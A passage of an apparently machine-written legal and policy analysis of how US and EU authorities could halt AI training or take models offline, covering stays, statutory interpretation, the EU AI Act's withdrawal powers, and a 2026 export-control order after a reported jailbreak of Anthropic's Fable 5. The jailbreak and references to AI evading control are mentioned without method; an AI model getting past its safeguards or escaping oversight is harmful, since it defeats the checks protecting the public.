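Before a final ruling, the developer would ask for a stay. Judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would injure others, and whether it would serve the public interest. Losing money for a few weeks often doesn't count as irreparable harm. It did in the eviction case because the landlords had no guarantee of recovering their rent. The developer could make the same argument if no law entitled it to compensation.

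The government's strongest argument would be the public interest. A judge who had read sworn evidence of an attack might leave the halt in place for a few days while the lawyers prepared. But the Supreme Court warned in the eviction case that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends". It cited its 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had believed necessary to avert a national catastrophe.

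### One undefined word

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an agency stop a training run if it poses an "imminent" risk of mass casualties, but doesn't define "imminent". The agency takes it to mean within a year, while the developer thinks it means within days.

For forty years, the agency would have had an advantage in that dispute. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their "independent judgment" on whether an agency has stayed within its authority, as Brookings' *As technology races forward* reports. A well-reasoned agency interpretation can still persuade a judge, but it isn't binding. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article from a conservative advocacy group's foundation, says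 the Court continued to stress fresh review of legal questions during its next term.

At Tarn Valley, the developer would cite the 1991 mine-safety decision that an imminent danger must be impending. If the judge agreed, a halt over misuse that was still months away would fail, and the agency would learn how the court read its trigger only after stopping the cluster. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, expected *Loper Bright* to encourage suits against agencies with broadly defined authority and to leave judges to decide technical questions outside their expertise.

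Congress can avoid much of this by authorizing the agency to define the word. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a statute can do so. One of its examples was a law on defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by NRC regulations. The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly. A halt law could let the agency define "imminent" by regulation, provided the definition covers only harm that could occur within ninety days. The agency would have to write that regulation before the emergency, or the first judge to hear a case might have to define the word anyway.

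The developer might then argue that Congress had given away too much power. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates authority must include an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses it. That test is easy to pass, and Gorsuch called it "relatively lax" after dissenting in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The challengers in that case attacked a law that lets the FCC collect money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no maximum, but the Court upheld the law six to three because Congress had stated the program's purposes and limited the amount to what was sufficient for them.

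The nondelegation doctrine still has some force. In 1935 the Court struck down a law that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress had not said when he should do so. A law that let an agency halt AI training whenever it saw fit would be open to the same objection. Listing the physical harms that justify a halt and limiting the halt to ninety days should be enough to answer it.

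### A fine for carrying on

Suppose the developer ignores a valid halt order and keeps training. The agency holds a hearing before its own judge and fines the developer $10 million for each day of training, and the developer demands a jury trial.

The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they were entitled to a jury in federal court. The Court reasoned that the fine was meant to punish, which is traditionally a matter for courts of law, and that the charge closely resembled the fraud claims juries had decided for centuries.

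The agency would reply that no eighteenth-century jury heard claims about disobeying a computing order. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let OSHA impose fines without a jury for breaches of new workplace safety duties. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case but did not overrule it, so the agency has a plausible argument. Lower courts later disagreed about FCC fines against telephone companies, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. The outcome is unverified.

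Congress could avoid this question by requiring the Justice Department to sue for the fine in federal court, where the developer could have a jury trial. The trial might be a year away, but the fine would grow each day in the meantime. At $10 million a day, it would reach $490 million over the remaining 49 days of the run, about twice the rent for that period.

None of this should delay the halt itself, because an order to stop training does not require the developer to pay anything, and judges have long issued comparable orders without juries. If the developer kept training, the agency could ask a judge to enforce the order on the same day, as bank regulators can. A developer that disobeyed the judge would risk punishment for contempt of court.

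### If Congress names the power

Most of these difficulties come from old or vague statutes. If Congress expressly let an agency order a company to stop training an AI model, the agency would have little need to search for clear authorization. McCarter & English's *The Loper Decision* similarly argues that *Loper Bright* changes little if Congress carefully authorizes an agency and the agency follows the required procedures.

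Four years after judges blocked the IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, Congress passed a law that named the app and required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American services that kept it running. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025 and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security.

The Justices disagree about how explicit Congress must be. In the tariff case, Barrett thought Gorsuch would require Congress to use precise language whenever it delegates a major power, while she would accept less obvious clues. Kavanaugh accused Roberts of demanding "magic words" under another name. A cautious drafter should name the acts an agency can stop, such as training, post-training, inference and the transfer of weights. Otherwise, an agency with power over "training" might be able to stop the North cluster but not the service on the South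 cluster.

The New Lines Institute (2024), a think tank, wants an AI agency to have explicit authority and some flexibility to adapt as the industry changes. These aims can conflict, but the statute could specify the acts and harms and let the agency update the technical definitions.

Courts also defer to agencies more on facts than on law. Once a judge has settled what "imminent" means, the judge would ordinarily give more deference to the agency's finding that a particular model creates an imminent risk. The Supreme Court went further in a 1983 case about the NRC's assumptions on storing nuclear waste, holding that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of knowledge. Predictions about AI risk would seem to qualify. But the agency would need real expertise and a record that explained its prediction, and a new agency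 acting overnight might have neither.

A national security purpose could also help the government defend a halt. Kavanaugh argued in the tariff case that Congress deliberately uses broad language in foreign affairs so that the President can respond to events. He cited the 2001 authorization of force after the September 11 attacks, which the Court had read to include detaining enemy fighters even though it didn't mention detention. Gorsuch would grant some of this latitude where the President also has constitutional power of his own. A halt to keep a foreign military from using a stolen model would therefore have a better chance in court than one based on the fear that an American model might evade its American developer's control. Because officials could be tempted to find a foreign threat in every case, a judge should ask for evidence of one.

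### Whether a training run is speech

Finally, the developer might claim that the First Amendment protects training or running a model as speech. It could argue that its engineers express choices through the model, that users have a right to receive the answers, and that a halt blocks both the expression and the answers in advance. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens.

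Several appeals courts have treated computer code that people write and read as speech, while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. An AI model's weights are a harder case because nobody writes them line by line and almost nobody can read them. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

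Even if a model's output is speech, an order to halt the computing may be lawful if it targets something other than that speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to seek to close a bookstore that customers were using for prostitution. Although the books were protected, the state was acting because of the prostitution. An order to stop the North cluster because thieves were copying the weights would be similar.

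The claim is stronger for the South cluster, where the public already uses the model, and strongest if officials object to the model's answers. An agency that stopped the service because the chatbot criticized the President would deserve to lose. A halt over instructions for making a pathogen falls between these cases, since the danger comes from the content of the answer. Congress could reduce the risk by forbidding halts based on a model's opinions and requiring a judge to review any halt of a public service within days of the order.

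## 2024 to 2026: the EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) expressly lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, and works mainly through its AI Office. The power covers models on the European market, so at Tarn Valley it fits the public service on the South cluster better than the training run on the North cluster.

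### How a model comes to the Commission's attention

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, from an unofficial online edition of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread at scale and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

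At a third of its maximum speed, the North cluster would pass that threshold on the fourth day of its run and reach about twelve times the threshold by day 41. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so classification should rarely delay a stop.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the panel's facts and reasons. The panel has 60 members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it uses its powers to assess the alert. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission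 can open an investigation without one.

The Commission will usually start by asking for documents under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's page *Article 91* on the Commission's website. The Act sets no minimum or maximum for that deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do this when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can hire independent experts and demand access to the model. A draft of the procedural rules would have extended that access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS.

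### The wording of Article 93

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* gives the text as of July 27, 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request providers to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the published summary of training data, and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
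- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Only mitigation measures require an evaluation and a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal, the Commission's most drastic measure, has no condition of its own. A developer would argue that lawmakers cannot have meant to make it easier to order a model's withdrawal than to order mitigation. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate. Both are good arguments, and a careful Commission would complete an evaluation first unless it had no time.

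The clause on compliance also has a gap. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models, such as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. If the developer at Tarn Valley left its model weights unprotected, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. But to get the weights secured, the Commission would have to complete an evaluation and request mitigation, or rely on the open-ended clause about restriction and withdrawal.

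The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. For a system, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes back or disables what customers already have. When customers reach a model only through the developer's servers, the two measures have much the same effect. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies people have downloaded.

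Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, the provider might promise to block requests for help with hacking and let outsiders test the block each month. Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue, no expiry date for a withdrawal and no criteria for rescission.

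### A request with a fine behind it

The Commission's power to halt a model is worded as a power to "request" measures, but under Article 101 it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recital, or statement of the lawmakers' reasons, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also describes these requests as a way to make the Act's obligations enforceable.

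Suppose the developer has a turnover of €10 billion and EU sales of €2 million a day. The maximum fine would be €300 million, or 150 days of EU sales. Before imposing it, the Commission would have to send the developer preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The developer could keep the model online in the meantime if it was willing to risk the fine, because Article 101 does not provide for a penalty that grows each day.

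The request is therefore weaker than an NRC shutdown order, which binds the plant as soon as it is served. It might still work faster than its wording suggests, because a large developer with European customers would have a lot to lose by openly defying it.

### Whether the Commission can act within hours

The procedural rights in Article 94 come from an older law on product safety, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it can seek and by when. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting.

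The authority can skip that period if a threat to health, safety or another public interest protected by the legislation makes the measure too urgent to wait. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This resembles the American rule that allows a hearing after an emergency stop, but the 2019 regulation sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing or the review.

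On paper, the Commission could request a withdrawal within hours. It does not need an alert or a dialogue first, and the clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation. But nobody has tested this reading, and the Commission has not set up a fast procedure for such requests. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains the detailed rules for these investigations. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, its scope clause covers evaluations under Article 92 and proceedings for fines under Article 101, but not requests under Article 93.

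The AI Act's chapter on enforcement against model providers also contains no power to issue provisional orders. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases after a prima facie finding of infringement. Bills in the US Congress would create emergency orders for AI. A European drafter could copy the Digital Services Act provision and add a deadline for the hearing that follows the order.

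How quickly the Commission can act also depends on how soon it learns of the danger. Under the voluntary code of practice that most large developers have signed, a company has up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so an official who relied on those reports could miss the first hours of an emergency.

### A challenge in Luxembourg

A developer has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission act. Only acts with binding legal effects qualify, so the Commission might argue that a request under Article 93 is not binding until a fine follows. The developer would answer that the law punishes it for refusing. That is probably the better argument, but no court has ruled on Article 93.

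A lawsuit does not suspend the measure, so the developer would also seek interim relief, the EU equivalent of a stay. The developer must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides. In a very urgent case, the court's president can suspend a measure before hearing from the Commission. EU judges seldom regard financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so interim relief would help a small developer more than a large one.

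Amazon's experience suggests how long a less urgent dispute can take. In July 2023 it asked the General Court to suspend a duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its store. The court's president agreed in September, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed his decision the following March. An AI company facing a withdrawal would have a more urgent claim than Amazon, and the Commission would have a more serious danger to cite.

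The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer that wins its case can also claim damages from the EU, but it must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it. An honest mistake by the EU about a difficult technical question would often not meet that test.

### From alert to withdrawal

Suppose the panel warns that the model on the South cluster can plan attacks on European water systems. The law sets the ten working days in the table below, and every other duration is an assumption. The urgent version assumes that an attack is already under way and that the provider cooperates.

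| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panel sends its alert | Day 0 | Hour 0 |
| AI Office informs the Board and requests information | Day 3 | Hour 2 |
| Provider replies | Day 17 | Hour 6, by phone |
| AI Office consults the Board and requests access to the model | Day 24 | Skipped |
| Evaluation begins | Day 31 | Skipped |
| Evaluation ends and the Commission proposes a withdrawal | Day 59 | Skipped |
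| Ten working days to respond end | Day 73 | Hearing comes later |
| Commission requests the withdrawal | Day 80 | Hour 12 |
| Provider ends access in the EU | Day 83 | Hour 14 |

In the ordinary case, almost twelve weeks pass between the alert and the model's withdrawal, and the law requires only two of those weeks. If the alert arrived on day 41 of the North cluster's run, the developer would finish training its next model 34 days before it had to withdraw the current one. This example allows four weeks for the evaluation, which could easily take longer if it involved a hard question about the model's abilities.

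The one weakness in the urgent case is that it depends on the provider's cooperation. If the provider refused at hour 12, the Commission's next step under the rules for models would be a fine, which could take months.

### European customers and American chips

A withdrawal under Article 93 ends the supply of a model on the EU market, whether or not customers pay for it. The developer at Tarn Valley could comply by blocking European users. The American hospital group would keep its summaries, and the South cluster's 30,000 chips could keep serving users elsewhere.

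These powers are harder to apply to the training run on the North cluster. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), makes the same exclusion but adds that the usual duties apply once such a model reaches the market. On that wording, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw while the new model was still in training.

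The Commission interprets its authority more broadly. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This view has some support in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends.

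If the developer was further training a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission could plausibly treat a pause in training as a mitigation measure. That argument is much weaker for a new model that no customer can use. A market withdrawal could therefore fail to address a danger like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to order Tarn Valley's cloud operator to cut power, even if the site were in Ireland. Access to hosting infrastructure for an evaluation would let experts examine a model but would not give them authority to stop the machines.

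### Stronger powers over AI systems

The Act gives national authorities firmer powers over AI systems, the products that companies build with models. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a model's weights. Under Article 79, a national authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system on its national market.

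Article 80 provides a similar process for systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 81 deals with disagreements between countries. Other authorities have three months to object to a national ban, and the Commission has six months from notification to decide whether the ban is justified. For practices that the Act prohibits, those periods are 30 and 60 days. Persistent paperwork failures can also lead to a high-risk system's withdrawal, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*.

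Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has held comparable powers over many of the best-known chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can require such a company to withdraw a system immediately or make it inoperable. If the company ignores a request to remove content or display a warning, and no other effective means would eliminate a serious risk, the office can have internet services restrict access to the site, which would end European access without the developer's cooperation.

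The Omnibus also added a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. For the developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day, less than the €2 million a day it earns in Europe. The developer might choose to pay the penalty and continue operating there, although the AI Office could add an ordinary fine.

The AI Office can enter a company's business premises in the EU and seal them for as long as an inspection requires. Because seals are for protecting evidence, they would be a poor legal basis for stopping the computers in a data hall. The office must send preliminary findings before it formally decides that a company has broken the Act, though it can use its general product-safety powers separately.

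So the Commission's fastest way to take the South cluster's service offline in Europe may be to treat it as a system rather than a model. But the AI Office would still need to identify a rule that the service had broken, and most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or later. A chatbot that helps someone attack a water system might break none of the rules for systems now in force. The model's provider could still be in breach of Article 55, but the Commission would have to act on that breach with its weaker powers over models.

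### The first four months

Three days before the powers took effect, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wanted firmer action, told her that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had a political reason for caution, because President Trump had just threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under another law.

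The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24 and says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who wrote it, represents providers and has seen the process from their side. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Arab48 instead connects the 30 companies with safety measures, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer safety questions.

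On September 11, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considered the Commission's public mention of a recall over specific incidents to be new. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, the Commission may depend heavily on developers' own tests, much as the NRC depended on FirstEnergy's account of its inspections at Davis-Besse.

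Virkkunen said in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. This claim is hard to judge because the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation, a fine or an Article 93 request by early December. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which limits what the Commission can enforce against them now.

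The procedural rules have developed faster than the cases. Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on August 10, covers how the Commission selects experts, opens proceedings and gives a company access to its file (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A further draft, on AI systems, would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies could see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers. These rules would help the Commission defend a fine years after an incident, but would not help an official take a model offline the same night.

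## June 2026: the US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government used export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, to take two of Anthropic's models offline. It did so about a day after a company warned it of a flaw. Unlike the European Commission, the US government had no power written for AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

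### From a warning to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still running when the deadline passed.

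A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

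Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic therefore needed a license to give access to a French engineer in its San Francisco office or to a customer in Paris. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

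The letter's terms still allowed Americans to use both models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, but a company facing criminal penalties had good reason to shut off access for everyone rather than guess its customers' nationalities.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

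Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and the two sides talked daily. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for more than 100 listed US institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter didn't mention Fable 5.

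Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models with important national-security capabilities, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

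It is unverified whether the government made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June 26 letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate. Any halt without rescission criteria carries the risk that officials will ask a company that is losing money for concessions that no statute requires.

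### A license requirement by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, administers the detailed export rules under the 2018 Act. It can impose a license requirement on one company by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

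Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required, which supports the government's position. But the technology must first be identified through a process that involves several agencies and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed such a process.

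The other ground was a rule that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The rule might justify blocking customers linked to those governments, but it is much harder to see how it covers someone with no such link, such as a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

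### Whether a prompt is an export

A "deemed export" occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights, that would fit this description fairly well. A Fable 5 user, however, sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, while the weights stay on those servers.

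BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

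The government has two plausible replies. First, access might eventually transfer much of the technology, because a competitor could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Second, the answers themselves might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds the second theory arguable, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build. The distillation theory would also justify a limit on mass querying better than a ban on asking even one question.

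In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control such access, though courts usually infer little from a bill that has not become law. Under the existing rules, the government probably has the better argument about model weights, and Anthropic the better one about ordinary users.

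R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the practical objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, since one company could end access worldwide in an evening. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### How little a court can review

A company that receives an export-control letter has fewer procedural rights than the owner of a nuclear plant or a bank. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to functions under the 2018 export law. The exemption covers notice and comment for rules, a licensee's right to a warning and a second chance, stays under section 705, and the courts' power under section 706 to set aside arbitrary decisions.

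A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted plainly outside their statute. The second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. A developer might therefore lose even if it has the better reading of "release." *Loper Bright* may not help much, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the review provisions that section 4821 excludes.

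The exemption also doesn't cancel limits in the export law, so a judge could still ask whether section 4817 required a process that Commerce skipped. The constitutional right to a hearing remains too. The 1908 poultry case would support a stop of a few days on urgent evidence, but it would be a weak defense for an eighteen-day stop without a written explanation.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It claimed the order went beyond what the export law and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. The outcome of the suit is unverified.

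### The evidence against Fable 5

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version the day after the shutdown. He said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government then acted "reluctantly", he said (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

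Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, but reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5.

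That comparison matters because withdrawing Fable 5 would do little to stop attackers who could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and a few examples in a report do not show everything an attacker could do with the technique. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

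In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot resolve the apparent conflict between the two accounts.

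Under the "adequate evidence" test used in nuclear regulation, a sworn statement from an Amazon researcher would probably have been enough to show that the jailbreak existed. The government would have had more trouble showing that an immediate stop was necessary, unless it had evidence of an actual attack or of abilities that other models lacked.

### The six drafting questions, applied to the letter

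Lutnick issued the order on his own signature. Kessler said it had no interagency review and needed none, although the State, Defense and Energy departments usually review license applications. Issuing the order required a finding of unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, but the letter gave Anthropic no facts it could respond to.

The order stopped access to the models but did not restrict training. A similar letter to the developer at Tarn Valley would probably end the South cluster's service for everyone, including the hospital group. The North cluster could keep training, since the letter would cover only the models it named. If Commerce also named the new model, the developer might have to remove its foreign engineers from the project while its American staff continued the run. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

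The published accounts of the letter include no deadline for review. Anthropic could apply for a license, but it had to apply to the department that had just restricted it. The four House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. They wanted an answer by June 26, and it is unverified whether they got one.

Anthropic and its customers bore the cost. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5, and a British MP said that UK hospitals had been using it. Like the buyer in the 1923 steel case, such customers would struggle to recover anything from the US government.

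### A last resort, or a grudge

The government has a reasonable defense for stopping the models on Friday night. Nolan reports that officials told Politico the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If officials believed that a dangerous tool was available to hundreds of millions of people, they could not reasonably leave the decision to the company selling it.

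It is a weaker defense of such a broad order. Commerce could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, or limited Fable 5 to known institutions as it later did with Mythos 5. The letter also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was a reason for the order, Lutnick could have told Anthropic and given it a chance to remove the partner.

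Critics suspected that a grudge was behind the order. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed all lawful uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute. Officials said they had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market matched Mythos.

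*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that the government acted purely out of a grudge against Anthropic. Still, the government only made a request of OpenAI, before a general release, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after one. The known facts do not prove that politics caused this difference.

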